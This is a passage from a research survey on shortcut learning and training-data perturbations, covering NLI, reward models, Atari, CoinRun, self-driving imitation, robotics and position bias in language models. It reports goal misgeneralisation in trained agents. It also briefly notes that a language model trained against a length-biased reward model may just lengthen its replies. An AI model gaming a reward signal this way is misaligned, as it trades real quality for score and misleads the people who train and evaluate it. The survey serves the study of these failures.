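Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, applied data augmentation to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "The actor saw the lawyer", but a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, usually predicted an implication in such pairs. The model had learned to check for shared words because, in MNLI, a second sentence made entirely of words from the first nearly always follows from it.

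HANS is a cue-conflict test for this heuristic and two more specific ones. The two sentences in each pair share their words, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. The researchers took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled each swapped sentence as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some labels were wrong because a swapped sentence can still follow from the original. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller also met the buyer.

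Adding 1,215 such pairs to the 297,000 in MNLI raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding 405 pairs raised accuracy on those HANS pairs to 71%, and adding 101 raised it to 46%.

However, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on pairs where judging by shared words gives the right answer. Part of the gain could therefore come from a general tendency to answer "does not follow". Averaging accuracy across the two kinds of pair separates this tendency from a real ability to tell them apart. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy before and after adding the 1,215 examples, and the averages are calculated from Min and colleagues' results.

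| Sentences in HANS | Does not follow | Follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| With relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| With conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| Second sentence is an unbroken part of the first | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
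| Second sentence is a complete clause or phrase of the first | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

The first three rows show real transfer, because the added examples did not target those constructions. In the last two rows, the model mostly just predicted "does not follow" more often, and on passives it got worse at telling the two cases apart.

Min and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that BERT already represented subjects and objects after pretraining, and that training on MNLI did little to make it use them. A few hundred examples would hardly be enough to learn English syntax from scratch. Mummadi and colleagues' image network likewise had shape features that it rarely used. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack a usable representation of passives. Adding passive sentences to the training data, even in equal numbers, did not help either.

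They also tried scrambling the words of both sentences and giving each pair a random label, to discourage the model from relying on shared words. With 1,215 such pairs, accuracy was 35%, not significantly better than without them. This is probably because scrambled sentences are easy to recognise, so the model can learn that their labels are unpredictable and keep using the heuristic on normal sentences. Swapped sentences still look like ordinary English, so the model has to use word order to tell the cases apart.

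### The dispute over edited examples

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers edited existing inference examples by hand, changing just enough to alter the correct label. They might change "A man is playing a guitar" to "A man is holding a guitar", so that "A man is making music" no longer follows. The rest of the wording stays the same, so only the edit accounts for the new label.

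Training on the edited examples discourages a model from guessing the label from the second sentence alone, because the same second sentence appears with different labels depending on the first. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 69% on the test set of SNLI, the dataset that the workers edited, but 44% when its training data included the edited examples.

The table gives accuracy for models that saw both sentences.

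| Training examples | Original test pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with the first sentence edited | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Including edited examples in a training set of 8,300 raised accuracy by 20 points on pairs with an edited first sentence and lowered it by 4.3 points on original pairs. On pairs with an edited first sentence, this training set also gave higher accuracy than 500,000 original examples. But the training and test edits came from the same procedure, so a model could do well by learning what such edits usually look like. The second row gives some reason for concern, because training only on edited first sentences did little to improve accuracy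 on pairs with an edited second sentence.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested models on other datasets in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They found that the edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and did harm on some challenge sets. Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. An edit teaches a model that the changed words matter, but it can also teach the model to ignore relevant words that the workers left unchanged. If many workers make the same kind of change, such as inserting "not", the edits can create a new shortcut.

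On this account, more varied edits should work better, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for that. The study used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely while reversing the opinion. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits made by hand. Sentiment is an easier case than inference, though, because many words in a review can each indicate the opinion.

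The two sides agree about what happens on edited test pairs but disagree about whether success on those pairs predicts success elsewhere. The evidence from other datasets supports the sceptics, at least for small edits to inference examples.

### When the intended feature is hard to extract

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, asked whether examples that contradict a shortcut teach a model the intended feature or only discourage the shortcut. They used toy tasks where they controlled how hard each feature was to extract. Adding counterexamples often lowered performance before raising it, and worked less well when the intended feature was much harder to extract than the shortcut.

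This fits Min and colleagues' results. Training examples with swapped subjects and objects helped BERT with relative clauses, where it apparently had the features it needed. On passives, the same examples made the model rely less on shared words but didn't give it a better rule. The path-star task is a more extreme case, because blocking the easy lookup left small transformers unable to learn most of the graphs.

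The same perturbation may therefore work on one model and fail on another. Pretraining can make the intended feature easier to extract, as it did for Lin and colleagues' arithmetic problems. If the feature is still hard to extract, adding more counterexamples may help less than training that breaks the task into smaller parts.

### Reordered premises and mismatched replies

In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models for logical reasoning on data that varied the order of both the premises and the reasoning steps. Independent premises can be shuffled freely, but a step must come after the steps whose results it uses. For example, if the steps compute a, then b, then a + b, the first two can be swapped but the third must stay last. The researchers represented these dependencies as a directed graph and used only orders that respected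 it.

They report better results on several reasoning benchmarks. The restriction matters because a fully random order would sometimes require the model to produce a result before it had written down the inputs for that result.

A reward model scores replies to a prompt and learns from pairs in which people preferred one reply to the other. If people usually prefer the longer reply, the model can learn the shortcut of scoring replies by length. Researchers have found such biases in released reward models. A language model trained to maximize a reward model's scores may then simply write longer replies.

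Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024, *RRM*) added preference pairs that included replies to unrelated prompts to a reward model's training data. A reply written for the prompt should score higher than one written for another prompt, whatever their lengths, and two replies written for other prompts should tie. A rule based only on length does no better than chance on the first kind of pair and wrongly picks a winner in the second. The added data raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, from 80.61% to 84.15%.

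These pairs force the model to use the prompt, but it can get them right just by checking that a reply is on topic. In the original pairs, both replies are on topic and the longer one still tends to win, so a model could check the topic first and then use length to choose between relevant replies. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem more directly by using a language model to write pairs that differ in one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, along with pairs that differ mainly in style and should tie. As with the edited inference examples, the language model that writes the pairs may leave stylistic traces that reveal which reply is meant to win.

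## Experiments on agents: random starts, moved goals and hidden history

An agent chooses a series of actions, and each action affects what it observes next. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward, such as points in a game, while imitation learning adjusts it to reproduce an expert's recorded actions.

An agent that acts over time can learn shortcuts that a classifier can't. If a game always unfolds in the same way, an agent can replay a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. If the reward is always in the same place, the agent can head there. An agent trained on recordings of an expert can continue its last action, because experts seldom change course abruptly.

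### Fixed action sequences in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play Atari 2600 games. In its original version, each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same effects. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates the weakness of this design with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In a predictable game, this amounts to an open-loop policy, which follows a plan whatever happens on the screen. In an earlier evaluation by Bellemare and colleagues (2015), the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

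One remedy is to start each game differently, either with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing or from a state taken from a human player's game. But the rest of the game stays predictable, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions for each starting state, and methods like the Brute still score well. In the game Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the environment executes

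Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action again with probability ς.

With ς = 0.25, the value used in the paper, a new action starts late a quarter of the time. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a step. A memorised plan with 20 changes of action runs exactly on schedule only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), but an agent that responds to the screen can adjust after a delay.

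The perturbation also has to leave the game playable. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump sends the character off the pyramid, so replacing some actions with random ones could kill even a good player. A sticky action only prolongs a move the agent chose, and the agent can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge.

The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions. DQN is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, and Sarsa(λ) makes similar estimates from hand-designed features.

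| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of ordinary agents too, both DQN and the stronger Rainbow, though Rainbow stayed ahead.

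Each agent in the table trained and played under the same conditions, so the results show that DQN can learn to play with delays, but not whether a DQN trained without them relies on memorised sequences. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) tested for such memorisation in a different learning agent. The version that had memorised sequences did much worse once they added mild randomness. A version trained with randomness handled it better but scored lower in the predictable game. Randomising the shortcut in the two-feature example similarly lowered in-distribution accuracy.

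### A coin at the right-hand end

Sticky actions disturb the timing of an agent's moves but not the layout of the game, so they can't stop an agent from relying on where the reward usually is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied this shortcut in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach.

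The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position never changed.

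During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" require the same movements and earn the same reward, so no training level favours one over the other. Moving the coin creates a cue-conflict test because the two then require different movements.

An agent can collect a moved coin without aiming for it, because many coins lie on its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to measure accidental collection. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible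 one, so the sight of the coin may have slightly influenced it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and moving it in more levels reduced the problem further. It is surprising that so small a share is enough, because an agent that always goes right would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward if it missed about 40% of moved coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test. The 2% may be enough because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level until time runs out, so these levels take up a larger share of the training steps.

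The training positions don't have to cover the whole level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could handle coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random in a region around the top right corner of a maze, the agent still used the corner as a cue unless that region was quite large.

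### What the moved coin leaves undecided

An agent that runs past the coin might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

However, the same network's critic, which estimates the future reward from each state, gave its highest estimates at the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The critic had thus learned a different shortcut from the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. "Go right" describes the agent's behaviour, but the experiment does not show that the network represents it as a goal.

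An agent that can find a moved object may still identify it by the wrong feature. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Randomising the position had prevented the agent from relying on location, but colour and shape still always occurred together during training.

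A shortcut can also be a useful step towards the reward. In a third game, the agent received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open another chest. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Resolving such ambiguities requires information that the training levels lack. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards. Their algorithm used the images to construct two candidate reward functions, and a person could then pick the right one. After further training with the chosen function, the agent collected 71.70% of coins. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates collected 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which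 makes the result hard to check.

### Choosing levels by regret

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which cue to randomise. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to find the informative levels without knowing the shortcut in advance.

They first explain why random sampling may not be enough. If the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the shortcut fails in a fraction α of training levels, an agent that follows the shortcut perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the shortcut. This proves only that the failure is possible. Whether it happens depends on which rule the network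 learns more easily, and Langosco and colleagues' agents improved even though the shortcut reduced their return very little.

The proposed alternative trains the agent to minimize its maximum regret, where regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest. If the agent heads for the corner of a maze wherever the cheese is, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere. If the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, its average regret is also at most ε on any mixture of those levels, however often the cheese is moved.

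In experiments on grid mazes, random sampling of levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find a policy with low maximum regret. They also need a generator that can produce the informative levels and a reward that is correct on those levels. Designers do not have to identify the shortcut, but they must decide what the generator can vary.

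### Driving by copying past motion

A car's recent path is a good predictor of where it will go next. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo found that a network trained to imitate human drivers could exploit this. They used about 60 days of recorded driving. The network receives overhead drawings of the road, traffic lights, route and other vehicles, and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. It predicts the car's path for the next two seconds.

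A network trained in this way may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings because the human driver has already begun to brake. When the network drives, the history contains its own motion, so it never starts braking.

To weaken this cue, Bansal and colleagues deleted the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. The network has to use the road and other vehicles in those examples. Copying still works in the other half, and since a missing history is easy to recognise, the network could in principle learn a separate rule for each case and go on copying when it drives.

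The researchers simulated 20 scenes with and without a stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles. The final model behaved correctly in all of them, which suggests that it didn't use its history as a shortcut. But every model they compared had trained with the deleted histories, so the experiments do not show how much the deletion contributed.

Their second perturbation changes the recorded path. It shifts the car's current position by up to half a metre in each direction and turns its heading by up to 60 degrees, then fits a smooth curve through this point and the original start and end. The recent motion now leads away from the lane and the correct path leads back, so continuing that motion gives the wrong answer. The altered examples also teach the network to recover from its own errors, which expert recordings rarely show. These examples count a tenth as much as real ones, to avoid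 teaching the network to swerve.

The researchers added the changes one at a time and tested each model in 20 simulated scenes per situation.

| Training | Recovery after leaving the lane centre | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with half of the histories deleted | 0% | Collides about half the time; sometimes gets stuck |
| Adding altered paths | 50% | Collides about half the time |
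| Adding penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors | 50% | Collides about half the time |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | 100% | Collides about half the time |
| The same penalties, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 100% | Collides 10% of the time |

With the altered paths alone, the model learned to recover at lower speeds but improved little around parked cars. The last model drove best around parked cars, but behind a slow car it was too aggressive in two scenes and grazed the edge of the road. The model in the row above did better behind the slow car.

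The usual offline test would have favoured the wrong model. When Bansal and colleagues compared predictions with 10,000 recorded human paths, the first model in the table made smaller errors than the last. The history in such a test always comes from a good driver, so a model that copies it can score well.

### Randomised simulation for robots

Researchers can control many cues at once in a simulator, but a network trained there may rely on details that differ in the real world. Domain randomisation varies irrelevant details, such as lighting and texture, independently of the right answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) notes that this encourages the network to ignore them.

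In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate a simple shape on a table from a single camera image. Every training image was simulated, with random lights, a random camera position, random unrealistic textures and up to ten other objects that the network had to ignore. Because the target's colour was random too, the network could identify it only by shape and size.

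On 480 real photographs the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The table shows the average error, in centimetres, when the researchers left out one kind of randomisation.

| Training | Target alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
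| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The last row looks like a case of shortcut learning. If the target is the only object on the table in training, a network can locate whatever is there without recognising its shape. This fails when other objects are present.

With 10,000 training images, performance fell significantly when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 textures. A network may learn a small set of textures individually instead of learning to ignore texture. The task was easy for this method because the table had a fixed height and the camera stayed close to its simulated position.

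### Shortcuts in collections of robot recordings

Current robot policies learn mostly from large collections of recordings, where researchers cannot randomise each scene freely. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to the way these collections combine smaller datasets that each have little variety but differ greatly from one another. For example, if one laboratory always films cup-stacking from the left and another always films drawer-opening from above, the combined collection contains two viewpoints, but a policy could still identify the task from the viewpoint. Varying the viewpoint within each task would break this link, just as several biographies of each person helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models more than variety across the collection.

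Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, leave the recordings unchanged and guide the model's attention instead. Their models are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate, smaller network, trained on human annotations, produces a mask that marks the robot and the objects relevant to the task. During fine-tuning, the loss is

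L = L_action + λL_mask,

where L_mask is the squared difference between the model's distribution of attention over the image and the distribution given by the mask. When the two losses pull the weights in opposing directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the mask's gradient. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. The finished robot runs without masks.

The model still receives the full image, so this is not a perturbation in the sense used here. Keeping the full image may be an advantage, because image classifiers trained on objects with the background deleted did not learn to ignore backgrounds.

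The researchers tested four models on eight simulated tasks. For the out-of-distribution test, they added three to five irrelevant objects with random positions and materials. The table shows success rates without and with the mask loss, averaged over the tasks from the researchers' results.

| Model | Ordinary scenes | Scenes with added objects |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% → 82% | 34% → 64% |
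| OpenVLA | 61% → 65% | 27% → 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% → 88% | 41% → 71% |
| Motus | 86% → 89% | 53% → 79% |

π0.5 learned five tasks on a real robot arm, including furniture assembly and cloth folding. In tests with irrelevant objects or an unexpectedly open cabinet door, its average success rate rose from 27% to 53%. Each single-task figure comes from only 30 attempts, so the smallest gain, from 47% to 57% on folding, could easily be due to chance.

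Sun and colleagues also report that the overlap between attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 for π0.5 in ordinary simulated scenes. This is weak evidence of a change in mechanism, because the loss trains attention to match such masks, and a model can attend to an object without using it correctly. The success rates are more convincing, but Sun and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding random objects to the training scenes, as Tobin and colleagues did, might produce a similar gain without annotation. The masks also depend on people's judgement of what is relevant, and Sun and colleagues expect them to fail when relevance is ambiguous, when objects are heavily hidden, or when scenes differ from the annotated ones.

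## How far released language models still depend on order and format

Developers rarely disclose the data behind a released language model, so outsiders usually can't tell which cues it was trained not to rely on. They can still change the order or format of a question and see whether the answer changes, as Lin and colleagues did with four models from 2024.

### Moving the right option

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion weights) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and GPT-5.2. They used MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, each with four options labelled A to D. They put the right option at A in every question and measured accuracy, then did the same for B, C and D. They measured position bias as the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest. For example, a model that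 scored 80%, 74%, 75% and 73% would have a position bias of 7 points.

The table gives the gaps in English. The models either answered directly or reasoned in writing first, and the prompt contained either no examples or five.

| Model | Average | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.7 | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
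| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.2 | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.8 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.6 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model depended heavily on the position of the right option. With five examples and direct answers, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when that option moved from A to B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, but size explains little of the variation among the other seven. The three largest average 4.0 to 4.6 points, while Qwen3-32B has the smallest average of all, lower than that of the larger Qwen3-235B. The 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so their total weight counts may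 exaggerate their effective size.

Examples in the prompt can add their own positional cue. Adding five examples widened the gap for direct answers from 8.6 to 19.8 points in Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed it in Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that the correct answers in the examples may fall on some letters more often than others. Shuffling the options within the examples would test this.

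When the prompt had no examples, asking the models to write out their reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points.

### The same questions in other languages

The researchers repeated the test on questions translated into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 25 questions per subject. The models received no examples and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

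| Model | English gap | Average gap in the other four | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 18.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 9.2 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 16.1 | 27.5 (Japanese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 9.8 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

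Some models have a large gap in only one language. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in the other languages, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic but no more than 3.7 elsewhere. Li and colleagues offer no explanation. These models' stability in English does not seem to come from a general rule for comparing options by content, because such a rule should work in any language the model understands well.

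### What the gap leaves out

A model can strongly prefer one answer position and still show a small accuracy gap between positions, because position matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing A 55% of the time and each of the other three letters 15% of the time. It scores 95.5% when the right option is at A and 91.5% when it is anywhere else, a gap of 4 points. If it knew half of the answers, the same guessing habit would produce a gap of 20 points. Some of the differences between models, and between languages, may therefore reflect how much a model knows.

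The gap also misses errors that cancel out. In the original MMLU, the right options are spread evenly over the four letters. A model that had memorised the letter for each question would be right about a quarter of the time wherever the researchers put the right option, so its gap would be close to zero. Researchers could detect this memorisation by checking whether the model chooses the same content each time the options move. Because the letters always stay in alphabetical order, the test also cannot distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A.

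### One useful document among twenty

In another experiment, each prompt contained 20 documents, only one of which held the answer. The researchers put that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, using 500 questions in each of four languages. The average gap between positions was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and between 3.2 and 4.1 for the others. Most models did best when the document came near the beginning or the end. Earlier research on this "lost in the middle" effect found drops of more than 20 points in GPT-3.5.

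Chance may account for much of the remaining gap between the best and worst scores. This gap can't be negative, so random variation tends to increase it. If moving the document between two positions changed whether one answer in ten was right, with gains and losses equally likely, the expected gap across five positions would be about 2.3 points. The seven larger models have gaps of 2.1 to 3.5 points in English.

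The documents may also have been unusually easy to tell apart, because the researchers drew the other 19 at random from the same dataset. A search system returns documents that resemble the right one, and position could matter more when documents are harder to tell apart.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In this mode, both models' accuracy varied less with the document's position. On multiple-choice questions, thinking reduced V3.2's gap, while V4 had little room to improve and became less accurate. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, which is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer. They also examined 65 document questions on which thinking had helped V3.2, and attributed about two thirds of the improvements to comparing documents better or picking out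 the relevant one. This explains why V3.2 became more accurate, but doesn't directly explain why position mattered less.

### Graph questions in another order

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the order of a graph's edges, the names of its nodes and the format of the text describing it. The benchmark had 49 kinds of graph question, with 100 graphs for each. The models tested included two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and the two G1 models, made by fine-tuning the Qwen models on graph problems from the same source as the benchmark. Fine-tuning had raised the 7-billion-weight model's overall accuracy from 34% to 69%.

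The table compares the 7B models on lists sorted by node number and on random shuffles of the same lists. Bipartite matching pairs as many nodes as possible across the two sides of a graph, and a topological sort orders the nodes so that every edge points forward.

| Question | Qwen-7B, sorted → shuffled | G1-7B, sorted → shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 30.0% → 31.3% | 74.0% → 49.0% |
| Number of separate pieces | 41.0% → 31.9% | 87.0% → 61.0% |
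| Bipartite matching | 14.0% → 0.8% | 85.0% → 7.9% |
| Topological sort | 29.0% → 25.5% | 74.0% → 74.3% |

G1 lost far more accuracy than Qwen on the first three questions, but it was still more accurate than Qwen on every shuffled list. Fine-tuning thus seems to have taught G1 some skills that work on shuffled lists and others that depend on the list's order. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, were steadier overall, but the larger one's accuracy on bipartite matching fell from 94.0% to 69.7%.

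A drop in accuracy after shuffling does not prove that a model was using a shortcut. In a sorted list, the edges that start at a node are next to each other, so the model can find most of the node's neighbours in one place. In a shuffled list, it has to search the whole list, which makes mistakes more likely even if its method is correct. An adjacency list gives each node followed by all its neighbours, so shuffling the list doesn't separate them. With that format, shuffling lowered G1-7B's accuracy on shortest paths only from 72.0% to 69.8%. Most of the 25-point loss on that question therefore probably came from scattering the edges.

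### New names and formats

Renaming the nodes is a cleaner test because it adds no such work. In the benchmark's matching problems, the nodes on one side of the graph are always numbered 1 to x and those on the other side have the remaining numbers, so a model can tell the sides apart without reading the edges. G1's accuracy on these problems dropped when the nodes were randomly renamed, which removes this cue. Herbst and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model regularities like this numbering.

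The paper nevertheless reports that fine-tuning reduced sensitivity to names, based on a second measure. When each graph was renamed ten times, G1's numerical answers varied less than Qwen's. Most of this difference follows from G1's higher accuracy, since correct answers agree with each other. On the hardest questions, however, the answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate, so their consistency is not evidence that G1 solved those questions using the graph's structure.

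For the format test, the researchers wrote the same edges as plain text, as JSON (a common data format) or as code for one of two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. They measured how much each model's accuracy on a question varied across the four formats. The average standard deviation was 5.9 points for Qwen-7B, 10.5 for G1-7B and 3.5 for the larger gpt-oss. G1-7B was most accurate with the plain-text format it was trained on for 28 of the 49 questions.

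PyG code caused most of G1's variation. It lists the start nodes of all edges in one row and the end nodes in another, so a model can find the other end of an edge only by counting to the same place in the second row. Positional binding is therefore part of the correct method, and a low score may just mean that the model counts badly.

Fine-tuning did not reliably help with unfamiliar questions either. G1-7B had the lower percentage error on only seven of 12 new kinds of question about the eigenvalues of matrices derived from the graphs.

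### Biases in reward models

Order also affects reward models, which score language models' replies during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

Five language models were tested for position bias using a multiple-choice question with the right option at A, B, C or D. The test checked whether each model gave the right answer the highest score. A second version listed the options in a sentence, with the right one first or last. All five models showed some bias. In the sentence format, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the others generally favoured the first.

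They then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a model's final activations over replies that chose a given position and subtracted the average over replies that chose another. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p associated with position. For any new activation h, the method replaces h with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of the activation that lies along p. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, before and after this correction, so an unbiased model would score zero.

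| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

The correction worked best on DeBERTa, which is the least useful of the five models because it did no better than chance at telling correct mathematical solutions of ordinary length from incorrect ones. The recent models improved modestly or not at all. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

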